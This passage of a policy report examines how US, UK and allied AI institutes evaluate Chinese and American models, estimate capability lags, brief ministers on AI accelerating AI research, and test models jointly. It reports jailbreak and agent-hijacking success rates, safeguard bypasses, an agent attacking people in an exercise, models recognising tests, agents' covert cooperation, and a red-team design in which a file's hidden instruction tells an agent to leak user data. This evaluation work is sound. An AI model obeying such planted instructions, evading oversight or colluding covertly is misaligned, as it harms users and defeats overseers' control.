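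NIST's summary overstates the evidence on cost. It states that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but this is based on only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. The summary also gives the hijacking and propaganda results only as ratios. "Four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, and that difference matters to a company choosing a model.

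### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. Some results in CAISI's table are slightly stronger than that summary implies. Kimi scored 50.5% on one of two cyber benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, though the two tied on the other. On one set of contest mathematics problems it scored 93.1%, the highest of the seven models in the table and just ahead of GPT-5.

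The censorship results were more informative than September's because CAISI reported them by language instead of as a single ratio. When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, Kimi's answers aligned with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A business that uses the model only in English can therefore see the result that applies to it. But CAISI tested only for the Chinese party's positions, so the results can't show whether American models favor their own government's views.

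CAISI next tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. The CAISI scores below help explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
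|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32%* | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

*CAISI estimated this score from a sample of the tasks.

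V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell well behind on the first three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is the right defense against a charge of picking tests that Chinese models fail. Its set is probably also better for comparing the most capable models, because the best models now score above 90% on the mathematics tests and a stronger model could score only slightly higher.

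Like DualChem, PortBench is private, so developers can't train on its tasks and outsiders can't check them. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench and by 16 on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, or only that PortBench is harder. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking exercises, which come from a public platform, so private questions don't fully explain its weaker results.

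CAISI reversed its earlier finding on cost. It looked for an American model with performance and a price per token similar to V4 Pro's, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which an institute tailoring its conclusions to please the government would probably have avoided.

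### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI estimates the lag with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

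CAISI expresses the gap as time by finding an earlier American model that performed at a similar level. For V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, released in August 2025. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, or only about half a month of progress at that rate.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's produced estimates of the same model's lag that differed by six months. CAISI weighted five subjects equally and tested V4 Pro's abstract reasoning only with ARC-AGI-2, so one set of puzzles carried a fifth of the weight. Two months later, CAISI evaluated another Chinese model without testing abstract reasoning and found a lag of about six months. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from the change in subjects.

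The formula also uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything. V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics but far behind it in hacking, so the eight-month figure is a poor guide to either. An official worried about cyberattacks needs the cyber figure, which CAISI has calculated separately since July 2026.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model with the six-month lag, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it close to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and close to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. CAISI judged it "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

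One of the cyber tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. In it, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score is the share of 16 possible attack abilities that the model achieves across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

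CAISI tried to get GLM-5.2's best performance. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The security findings were much better than DeepSeek's. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. In its public summary, which quotes no politician, CAISI (2026) calls the overall security picture "mixed". The full assessment has no section on cost or censorship, so it doesn't show whether CAISI's earlier findings on those subjects still held.

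A week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint cyber evaluation. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests. They disclosed that the model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and gave that score a wider margin of error.

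Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench, slightly above the figure CAISI gave for Mythos Preview in July, but CAISI counted the best of three tries for GLM-5.3, which raises the score.

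Japan's AI Safety Institute has since run the same benchmark, which gives an unusually direct check on the American numbers. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 in the institute's first run, lower than its predecessor. Staff checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34.

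That is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai itself reported, and CAISI's figure was higher than both. For GLM-5.2, the Japanese result after the fix works out at 21.0%, almost identical to CAISI's 21.4%. If CAISI were marking Chinese models down, its scores should have been lower than the others in these comparisons.

The Japanese mistake also shows how easily a tester could accidentally underrate a foreign model. If the institute had stopped at 0.61, it would have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse than the old one. CAISI takes the sensible precaution of reproducing a developer's results, but for GLM-5.2 it did this on question-and-answer tests, which could miss a fault that appears only when a model has to use tools.

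### Did the security tests treat the models alike?

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American companies' external safeguards, such as separate filters, when measuring the models' abilities. It turned them on for the security and safeguard tests, and it ran the Chinese models with no added filters. All the models kept any refusals their developers had trained into them.

CAISI explained that each setup matched what a user would get. A bank that buys access to GPT-5.5 gets OpenAI's filters with it, while a bank that downloads GLM-5.2 has to supply its own. The comparison is fair for the bank, but it is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train less secure models, because part of the American advantage comes from the filters. Z.ai's own online service might also have done better, since CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' services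 could give different results.

The models in these tests were either American and closed or Chinese and open, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. Adding an American open-weight model without filters would largely solve this problem. CAISI compared one such model, gpt-oss, with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but NIST's summary reports only a combined jailbreak response rate of 8% for the American models.

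Anthropic's research on GLM-5.3 has the same weakness, because Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and so has an interest in the results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The finding about GLM-5.3 is still plausible, because CAISI had already found that the model's predecessor would help build attacks.

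Because of the difference in safeguards, the Chinese models' lag of several months in capability may overstate the protection that the American lead provides. A criminal has to get past an American model's filters but can use all the capabilities of a downloaded Chinese model.

### AISI's estimate of the gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures a related gap, comparing open-weight models with closed ones rather than dividing them by country. It covers only cyber ability and estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten.

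The range of estimates comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few cyber ranges.

| Model | CAISI's estimate of the lag | AISI's estimate of the lag |
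|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months overall | 5 months on short cyber tasks, more on The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | 4 months on short cyber tasks, 7 on The Last Ones |

The institutes agree where they measured nearly the same thing. Using largely different tasks, both found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Their figures for V4 Pro are not directly comparable, because CAISI's eight months covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. The gap between that figure and the other institute's "four to seven" therefore does not show that CAISI exaggerated.

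AISI's headline slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags. It applies the four-to-seven-month range to both models, but on The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new. However, AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

AISI and CAISI reported different price gaps for V4 Pro, largely because they compared it with different American models. AISI found that tasks costing $12.50 with Opus 4.5, an expensive model, cost $0.28 with V4 Pro. CAISI found V4 Pro only somewhat cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model, on most benchmarks. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer looking for the best price at a given level of ability, while AISI's better shows how much cheaper hacking becomes once an open model catches up with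 an expensive closed one.

Other estimates fall in a similar range to CAISI's, which would be surprising if politics had distorted CAISI's numbers much. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

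### Bias in the measurements and in the presentation

Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, sharply criticized the first DeepSeek report in an October 2025 essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He considered the report a political attack presented as science and stressed that it offered no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He was right that NIST's summary describes no hidden malicious code. The summary describes models that are easy to misuse and easy for third parties to mislead. These weaknesses are real problems, but they are different from sabotage by the developer.

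CAISI does not appear to have replied to Hartford directly. Its later reports address part of the criticism by explaining the setup in more detail and presenting favorable results prominently. NIST's titles also changed, from announcing "shortcomings and risks" in 2025 to simply naming the model in 2026.

Lutnick's two claims are less well supported than the test results. "American AI dominates" was a loose but defensible description of the DeepSeek scores in September 2025. It would be hard to apply to cyber ability a year later, when the Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, 8.34 to 5.22. The claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous depends mostly on things CAISI's benchmarks do not measure, such as whether China could cut off supply or collect users' data. Running an open-weight model on a company's own servers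 reduces both risks, because the model can run without contacting its developer and the developer cannot withdraw it.

CAISI's choice of what to publish creates a subtler bias. Most of its work on American models is unpublished, so a reader could easily conclude that Chinese models have more flaws just because CAISI has published more about them. CAISI could correct this by publishing a report in the same format on at least one American open-weight model.

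## How findings reach ministers and officials

Few ministers will read a technical report on a cyber range. AISI's staff, a developer or a civil servant usually shortens a finding several times before it reaches a minister, leaving something out each time.

| Format | Main readers | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Researchers, developers and security specialists | Raw transcripts and details that would help an attacker |
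| Blog post | Journalists, policy staff and other evaluators | Many of the test's conditions and most of its statistics |
| Part of a developer's system card | Customers, researchers and journalists | Most of the method |
| Private briefing | Ministers, security officials and developers | Outside scrutiny |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Policy staff across government | Results for particular models |
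| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments worldwide | Results from the latest few months |

On its front page, the AI Security Institute gives just a range, four to seven months, for its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. An official who reads only that page gets a usable number but can't tell that the gap was wider on long attacks, which matter more to someone defending a hospital.

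Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is well over 100 pages long and includes a short account of AISI's tests. Anthropic wrote nearly all the rest, including the case for releasing the model. AISI can also publish its own report, as it did for Zero Energy, but by then journalists may have written their stories from the developer's card.

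Institutes share their most sensitive findings in private briefings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The developer needs the details of each one to fix it, but the public learns little more than how many were found. Keeping the details private is sensible, though it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the vulnerabilities were.

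### Two reports for a wider audience

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. It is meant for people who need to know where AI is heading more than how one model scored. AISI reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took ten minutes of work for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

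The report also gave the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks that AISI later cut to 4.7 months. Doubling times are easy to remember, but plans based on them are very sensitive to the exact figure. If models can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, getting to 40 hours, about a working week, takes log<sub>2</sub> 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings. That is about 43 months at eight months each, or 25 months at 4.7. An official who planned around December's figure and missed the correction would expect models to reach that point about a year and a half too late.

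The *International AI Safety Report* covers the whole research literature rather than one institute's tests. Governments agreed to it at the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Around 100 experts contribute to each edition. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel that reviews the drafts. The report describes the evidence and the disagreements among experts but doesn't recommend particular policies.

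AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Its staff organize the drafting, collect reviewers' comments and see the report through to publication, while Bengio and the writers control the content. The report also draws on AISI's research, so an official who finds the same claim in both the report and AISI's own work shouldn't count it as two independent confirmations.

The International AI Safety Report has too many reviewers to keep up with AI. Its first full edition includes evidence up to 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, added a note about them before it came out in January. His team has since published shorter updates between editions.

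That first edition also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that prove unnecessary if they act early, or act too late if they wait for firm evidence. Two years later, AISI's directors raised much the same problem with the Prime Minister.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote to the prime minister about AI that helps to build more capable AI. Researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it needed no people at all. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated Sunday 29 November, and Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day.

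The directors wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this has sped up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build models alone, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The most detailed public evidence on this comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR's main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced since October 2025 at roughly twice their rate over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty".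 Salvaggio, who is skeptical of the wider idea of recursive self-improvement, adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

METR's result combines evidence of different strengths. The benchmark scores are measurements, and the doubled rate of progress is a trend drawn through them. The share due to AI is expert judgment, and outsiders can't check it without the redacted parts. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had said it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

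Even if METR is right, a doubling is a long way from AI that needs no people. A project could go twice as fast with people still doing half the work at their old pace, if AI did the other half almost instantly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day Burnham spoke, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The claim that full self-improvement is getting closer is therefore expert judgment, though the trend gives it some support.

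The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". This claim is based on measurement. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of the models it tested, watched an agent attack real people during one of its own exercises, and shown that a model often identifies its situation as a possible test. The directors added that there is "no reliable evidence" that the techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is an expert judgment about what research has not established, but a hurried reader could easily take it as the stronger claim that the techniques will fail.

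The letter's broadest conclusion is that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they had a measured trend for capabilities, the shrinking doubling time for cyber tasks. Nobody has a doubling time for oversight. AISI's research on monitoring suggests that some ways of supervising models are getting weaker, but it doesn't give a rate that can be compared with the cyber trend. The conclusion is therefore an expert judgment, and the directors were right to be highly uncertain about it.

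The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This too is a judgment, and probably the letter's most consequential sentence. If it is right, a minister who waits for a measurement will get it too late to use it. The warning is hard to test, because a lack of clear evidence would fit both a sharp acceleration nobody has noticed and no acceleration. The redactions in METR's report make the warning more plausible, since they show that a developer can see evidence that a government can't.

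### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and question the Prime Minister several times a year. Liam Byrne, whose committee had reported on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked him about AI-enabled attacks and companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham answered by reading out two passages from the letter, including the words "highly uncertain" in each.

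Between the two passages he added his own comment that "it would appear" the prospect of self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript places this outside the quotation. The directors' words just before this comment were about how uncertain that prospect was.

Burnham followed the letter with a statistic from another source, saying that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, so the increase could have been from five reports to six or from 500 to 600. Victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI, particularly in a month when an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was in the news. The statistic may well reflect a real change, but it is much weaker evidence than AISI's tests, and listeners heard both as part of the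 same argument.

The Prime Minister's Office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was less careful than the Prime Minister was. It mentions the letter but leaves out the words "highly uncertain", and it quotes Burnham as saying that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Officials put the release online ten minutes before the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter, so a journalist in a hurry would have read the more confident version first.

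News stories reported the letter differently. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted the main conclusion with its caveat and covered the rest of the letter most thoroughly. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), also kept the caveat but attributed Burnham's phrase "a lot closer" to AISI. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), correctly attributed the phrase to Burnham but wrote that AISI believed its conclusion "though is not certain".

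| Account | "Highly uncertain" | "Has come a lot closer in recent months" |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham, in the transcript from Byrne | Reads it out twice | Burnham's own comment |
| Prime Minister's Office | Leaves it out | Does not use the phrase |
| Self | Keeps it | Does not use the phrase |
| The Straits Times | Keeps it | Attributes it to AISI's letter |
| ABC News | Weakens it to "not certain" | Attributes it to Burnham |

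The two slips are small, but both make the reported claims seem more reliable. "Not certain" suggests that you are fairly confident, whereas "highly uncertain" suggests that you could easily be wrong. A politician's comment carries more weight if readers think it came from a technical institute. None of the three news stories mentions AISI's point that progress could slow down.

The reporters most likely made the slips because they were working quickly to cover a live hearing. AISI could have made the slips less likely by starting the letter with a short summary that gave each main claim, how confident AISI was in it, and the kind of evidence behind it. Reporters tend to copy sentences that already fit into a story.

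### From the letter to the G20

Burnham then set out four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027. People should keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested in his testimony that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should be used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

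Some of this fits the letter closely. If evidence of an acceleration appears first inside a company, there is a good argument for requiring the company to disclose it and for placing independent people where they can see it. But the letter's findings would also fit other policies, including a pause in development or a national licensing law. The principle that AI should be a force for good is a value judgment, so no test could support or undermine it.

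The timing also makes it unlikely that the letter produced the principles. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday, the letter is dated Sunday, and he testified on Monday. He told MPs that his intervention had come from AISI, the companies and other leaders. Byrne said the principles echoed his own committee's report. AISI had probably been advising on the subject for some time, and the letter gave the Prime Minister a version of that advice he could quote.

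Any agreement would also need the support of governments that haven't accepted AISI's judgment. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the backing of both the United States and China. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### A published letter and a private briefing

In a private briefing, AISI's directors could have named companies, described unreleased models and used secret intelligence. They could also have been blunter, since no journalist or investor would be listening. Burnham could have asked what "highly uncertain" meant and got an immediate answer.

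A published letter gives up most of that, but people outside the government can check it. Anyone can compare Burnham's testimony with the text and see where he went further than his advisers. MPs can quote the letter back to him in a year, which makes it harder for him to ignore. His follow-up to the committee that evening, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), adds to the public record. The White House, by contrast, is not releasing its framework for evaluating frontier models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

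Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. If a prime minister decides which letters become public, people will mostly see the institute's overall judgments when those judgments suit the government. AISI may have written equally frank letters that no minister wanted to release. Publishing an assessment every six months, whatever its conclusions, would mostly solve this problem.

### Informing or advocating?

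The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "to shape global policymaking" among its aims, but the letter went further than its usual reports of what models can do. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" at the time, as calls for regulation grew louder. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted give an overall judgment of the danger, though they don't ask for a law or a treaty. People who broadly trust AISI's tests can reasonably disagree about whether it should make such judgments.

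A prime minister can't make policy from a list of test scores, so someone has to combine them into a view of how worried to be. The best reason for AISI to do this is that otherwise someone else will. Burnham had spoken to the heads of two AI companies the day before the letter's date. If AISI had sent him only measurements, his overall picture might have come mainly from people with products to sell. Few people outside the companies have tested as many models as AISI's staff or are better placed to make the judgment.

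An institute can also mislead ministers by keeping quiet. If AISI's directors privately thought that oversight was falling behind but published only cyber results, ministers would reasonably conclude that hacking was their advisers' main worry.

However, giving an overall judgment risks the trust that AISI has earned by measuring things. People who think recursive self-improvement is a fantasy may now be quicker to dismiss AISI's cyber tests, which don't depend on it. They could include American officials, and AISI learned in the autumn how much its access depends on Washington. AISI also has an interest in the judgment, because a government that fears losing control of AI will probably spend more on the institute that studies the problem. The letter also supported what the Prime Minister already wanted to say, so critics can cite it as evidence that the institute serves his agenda.

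AISI's recent forecasting mistakes have mostly been underestimates, both of the trend in cyber abilities and of how long Zero Energy would hold out. This doesn't fit well with the suspicion that AISI exaggerates, because an institute trying to alarm ministers would probably have overestimated instead. It doesn't show that AISI's judgment about oversight is right.

The argument for stating the judgment seems stronger, provided that AISI keeps it visibly separate from its measurements and leaves policy choices to ministers. AISI should also use numbers, because "could advance faster" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 60% chance, and a government might respond very differently to each. British intelligence analysts already use a standard scale, familiar to officials who read their reports, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. AISI could give a wide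 range if its directors were very unsure. It could then publish a score of its past forecasts every year.

There is decent evidence that numbers communicate uncertainty better than vague phrases such as "highly uncertain". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by David Budescu and colleagues, found that readers gave the panel's probability words much milder meanings than the panel had defined, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, found that a numerical range lowered readers' trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

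### How officials use what they read

No published study appears to have tracked who in a minister's office read an AISI report and what they did with it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Burnham had four pages to choose from and read MPs two overall judgments, then gave a statistic from elsewhere. MPs seem to want judgments too. When Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, she asked two questions that a benchmark score doesn't answer: how confident the government was in developers' pre-release testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons).

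Research on other subjects suggests that officials pay too little attention to uncertainty even when a report states it clearly. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave policymakers and others new results from studies of development programs. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how wide the margins of error were. If ministers behave the same way, they may respond to a highly uncertain warning almost as they would to a firm one, or dismiss it because it is unwelcome.

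Officials sometimes act on research when it comes with a step they can take. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, describes an experiment with Brazilian mayors. The researchers told some of the mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to start sending them. But letters are cheap, and mayors can send them on their own authority. A finding that oversight may be falling behind gives a health minister or the head of a water regulator nothing comparable to do. AISI's reports would probably be used more if it wrote separate versions for the people who run particular services, each tied to a decision they can make.

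## Joint work between national institutes

Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and expensive tools, and few governments can afford as much of either as Britain, so sharing the work spreads the cost. An institute that runs the same test as its counterparts can also see when its result differs from theirs and look for a mistake. A finding is also harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda if several governments reached it, which would help CAISI in particular when it tests Chinese models.

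### The international network

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. Their institutes and government offices launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024), which built on a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul that May.

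The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch, and the US institute was the network's first chair. At the launch, members and private foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, rather than for joint testing. The network doesn't appear to have a testing budget, so each institute has to find the staff and computing power for its share of the work.

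In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI announced the change on 8 December, and the trade publication MLex immediately pointed out the missing word in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The official explanation, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the network's priorities had evolved and that measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The UK also took over as the network's coordinator.

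The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year, so politics probably played a part in the renaming. But the new name is a fair description of the network's work, which had concentrated on methods of measurement since its first joint exercise.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to find out whether three teams could get the same results. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy to distinguish between good models, but this mattered little for that purpose.

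At first they couldn't. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

To explain the gap in mathematics results, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced it to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. Without this check, Singapore would have reported that the model got one question in ten wrong, when the corrected figure was about one in 26.

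The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Each team had correctly measured something slightly different, so debugging could not have reconciled the scores. If a government had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the American institute would have put the model above it and the other two would have put it below.

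The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written all its worked examples in English, which may have hurt the model's performance in the other languages.

### Ten languages

A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and no single institute is likely to employ native speakers of every language that matters. The second exercise, in February 2025, drew on the network's members for this reason. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. Human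 annotators and a third AI model then judged the answers.

On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japan's own tests, attacks written in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

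The results on the AI judge were more useful to other testers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 of them. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported about 10% of the answers as unacceptable, when the true figure was about 20%. The judge often missed answers that gave harmful information after opening with a warning.

Local knowledge also exposed problems with the questions. Canadian staff pointed out that a prompt meant to test for copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. In Telugu, some answers were so garbled that annotators could mark them as harmless. Poor fluency in a language can therefore make a model look safer, and its safety score may fall as its fluency improves.

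### Testing agents together

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

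*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on fraud and data leaks, using 158 tasks and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A few were risky only because they were vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with other contacts.

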